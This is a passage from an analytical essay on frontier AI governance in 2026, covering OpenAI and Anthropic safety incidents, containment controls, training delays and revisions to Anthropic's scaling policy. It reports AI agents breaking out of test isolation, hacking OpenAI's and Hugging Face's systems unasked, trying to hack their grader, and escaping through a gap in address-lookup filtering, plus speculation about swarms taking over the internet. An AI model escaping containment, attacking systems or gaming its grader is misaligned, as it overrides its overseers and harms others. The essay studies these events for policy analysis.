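OpenAI's tests of hacking ability caused the most serious incident of the summer, which OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes in general terms. The company was testing models with reduced safeguards to measure everything they could do. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems. They also broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, though nobody had told them to attack it.

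*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) adds that the attackers were a swarm of AI agents that also tried to hack the program grading their performance, and that some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei argues that equally misaligned and more capable agents could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could be able to take over the entire internet.

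The incident was informative because the safeguards were off. Ordinary use behind filters might not have produced anything like it for years. But the containment failed, so another company bore some of the risk without agreeing to it. The incident was also an accident precursor, though nobody can yet use it to reliably estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the incident and the early results for Astra as reasons for stronger monitoring and security. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The company also tightened its models' isolation, network access and permissions. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI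 Training* (Heath, 2026) describes a shift of resources towards safety.

The tighter controls soon failed as well. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on 20 September a research model escaped a restricted training environment by exploiting a gap in the filtering of internet address lookups. The kill switch also failed, according to the article's headline. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October.

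OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the controls that followed. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and OpenAI has its strongest models continually try to break the containment. A central system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI also reviews models before they move from research to staff use, and again before release.

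This sequence meets much of premise 4, since people collected the evidence, understood it and changed the system within weeks. The new controls directly address the September failures, but that doesn't show how reliable they are. By the rule of three, 100 successful drills of the new stop system would show only that it fails less than about 3% of the time. Using AI models to test their own containment is a good way to find gaps quickly, but a model trying to escape might not report the gap most useful for escaping.

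OpenAI published its account seven weeks after training had restarted, so outsiders could not use it to judge that decision. The company's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes a more formal process for later decisions, in which developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper treats full safety cases as an aspiration because AI systems behave in hard-to-predict ways at each new level of ability.

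The argument had also moved to an earlier stage of development. GPT-2's developers worried about what the public would do with a finished model, but the incidents of 2026 happened in the laboratory, during tests and training. Systems that can act on their own create risk before anyone releases them, so a policy that applies only to releases does not cover all of the risk.

### Slowing down to learn

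In September 2026 Amodei argued for developing AI more slowly so that researchers could learn more from current models. Critics of AI had called for a pause as early as 2023, but he thought a pause then would have achieved little because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying them to prevent such behaviour would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Current models can do both, and Amodei calls them an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He thinks an extra year or two of research before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

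This reverses the usual conclusion of the argument for deployment. People still have to build a system, and often use it, before they can learn from it. But once they have it, the next system adds danger faster than they can learn from the last one. Suppose people learn at a steady rate and need a year to learn all they can from a model, but the developer replaces it every four months. They will have learned only a third of what they could by the time its successor arrives. If the developer held the level of ability fixed for a year, they would have time to learn the rest, even if millions of people kept using the existing model.

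Amodei's case assumes that the lessons will apply to more capable systems, which his critics doubt, and that developers will use the time for safety research. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, proposes laws based on five principles:

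1. Companies would have to assess the risks of new models.
2. Outside organisations would test and audit them.
3. Evaluators with access like that of employees would work inside the companies.
4. A speed limit would prevent AI systems from improving their successors without human involvement.
5. The development of the most capable models would slow down so that safety could keep pace.

As a speed limit, Amodei suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help build the next one. The waiting period would be fixed at first, unlike the adaptive speed limit in economic theory, but an agency could extend it. Anthropic itself will try a 14-day waiting period.

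The essay also announced that Anthropic had moved the start of *pretraining*, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage. The headline of Nolan's article refers to a delay in the model's release, but the article itself says that Anthropic postponed training. The release will presumably be later too as a result. Anthropic did not withdraw its existing models or stop its other research.

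According to Amodei, no incident prompted Anthropic's decision to delay training its latest model. The company wanted better security for the weights and better alignment before it trained a more powerful model. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic is right to make further delay the default. But the passage announcing the delay does not specify a test that Anthropic must pass before it resumes training, so the company will decide for itself how much progress is enough.

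Six weeks is about a ninth of the shorter period that Amodei had said would greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives estimates by the AI Futures Project of how far each measure would postpone dangerous abilities:

| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day waiting period throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all office work |
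| 60- to 90-day waiting period from January 2027 | About 2 months for AI research, 3.5 to 5 months for office work |

The first figure is so low because research continues during the delay, and Lifland thinks it is probably a slight underestimate. All the figures come from a model with wide uncertainty. Lifland welcomes the waiting period but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore require an international agreement. If Lifland is right, Amodei is correct about the value of more time, though he has gained very little.

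A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining other models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. The public cannot check this. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors did not seem to regard the delay as a serious loss, although other news may have affected the price.

### Commitments that changed

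Anthropic has revised its policy often. The revisions matter here because the argument depends on rules that hold when they become inconvenient.

| Version | Some of the changes |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Replaced preset tests with a case that a model is far enough below a threshold; moved full assessments from every three months to every six |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below |
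| 2.2, May 2025 | Took sophisticated insiders out of ASL-3 security |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Separated the company's own plans from what it recommends for the whole industry |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, request outside reviews of its risk reports |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Redefined the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
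| 3.4, July 2026 | Redefined the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |

Some of these changes strengthened the policy, and others were based on experience. Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that it had completed one set of tests three days late, and explained that the longer interval would prevent rushed work. But drug companies under accelerated approval also revised deadlines after missing them. Changes to the threshold for AI research create a related problem. Version 3.0 set the threshold at AI that could compress two years of progress into one. Version 3.1 specified that this meant progress in overall capabilities, and version 3.4 added that AI could dramatically speed up research without crossing the threshold if other factors were slowing progress equally. Each clarification has a rationale, but readers who see only the latest one will miss how much the definition has changed.

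The largest change was in version 3.0. Anthropic had previously promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) drops that unconditional promise because, if a careful developer stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen". The critics' charge is therefore partly correct on the company's own account, since Anthropic weakened the commitment because of a forecast about competition, without evidence that the safeguards were unnecessary.

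Earlier policies contained narrower escape clauses. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique of the 2024 version, points to a footnote under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's contribution to the total risk would then be small. OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The company would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

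Whether such a clause makes sense depends on the kind of harm. If a filter stops someone from getting help with a weapon, but an equally capable rival has no filter, the person will use the rival, so the filter prevents little. But if the harm is an AI system escaping its developer's control, one developer's safeguards still reduce the total risk when a rival has none. Suppose each of two developers runs a 1% risk of such a disaster with safeguards and a 5% risk without them, independently of the other. The total risk is 1.99% if both keep their safeguards, 5.95% if one drops them, and 9.75% if both do. The second developer's decision adds 3.8 percentage points, nearly as much as the 3.96 added by the first.

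*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, judges that it is better on balance for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. It adds that the overall effect depends on how Anthropic applies the new policy and how competitors react. Eleven other companies have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, so they may also copy its exceptions. The judgment is reasonable, since a false promise would give outsiders misplaced confidence, but an honest statement that a company may continue under pressure also leaves them with less protection.

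Version 3.4 still limits how Anthropic can change its mitigations. When a risk report describes a mitigation, the company must either follow that description or document and report any noteworthy changes, and it should try hard to prevent lasting changes from significantly raising the risk. If the company relies heavily in a report on the argument that competitors are just as dangerous, its board and the trust must approve the report. For ordinary reports, the chief executive and one other officer decide.

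The policy also retains one strong promise to delay. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon match it, the company will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so this condition may seldom apply. To the company's credit, the November delay went beyond what such a promise would require, but a voluntary delay is also easier to end than a required one.

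### Who can check

In October, Amodei defended Anthropic against nine complaints from Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. They included the company's enormous purchases of computing power, its use of AI for a growing share of its research, and quiet changes to its safety commitments. Calvin argued that Anthropic's staff would have condemned OpenAI for the same behaviour. Amodei replied by listing nine decisions that had cost the company money or slowed it down, including the decision to delay Mythos.

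In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz (the blogger thezvi) credits Anthropic with making substantial sacrifices for safety but still considers its safety culture inadequate. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz objects that racing to build the best model to set a good example encourages others to race too. Neither list of nine can settle the dispute, because a company may make real sacrifices and still weaken the rules that matter most. It would help more to know what evidence the company had when it decided on each change.

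That evidence is mostly private. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026), Amodei admits of Anthropic's long safety reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". He proposes letting independent evaluators work inside the company, as some bank supervisors do, to check its practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this in September without waiting for its competitors, and the work had begun by November.

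METR, an independent evaluator, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Nobody could have learned this from Anthropic's public products alone. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

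Version 3.4 requires an outside review of a risk report if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, though that review may be private. It also requires one if the report covers models past the threshold for AI research and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. In a public review, the reviewers see almost everything and may publish their disagreements. The policy gives them 30 days to comment and does not require Anthropic to wait for their comments before acting, so they can expose a bad decision to lift a mitigation but cannot prevent it.

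OpenAI has proposed rules that would bind competing developers. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would agree on limits to how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and would raise the limits as confidence in safety grew. Before passing each limit, they would have to show that their safeguards were adequate. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. The plan is close to an industry-wide criterion for lifting mitigations, and it would weaken the excuse that a rival might go first. OpenAI has not yet proposed where the first limit should be or what a developer would have to show to pass it.
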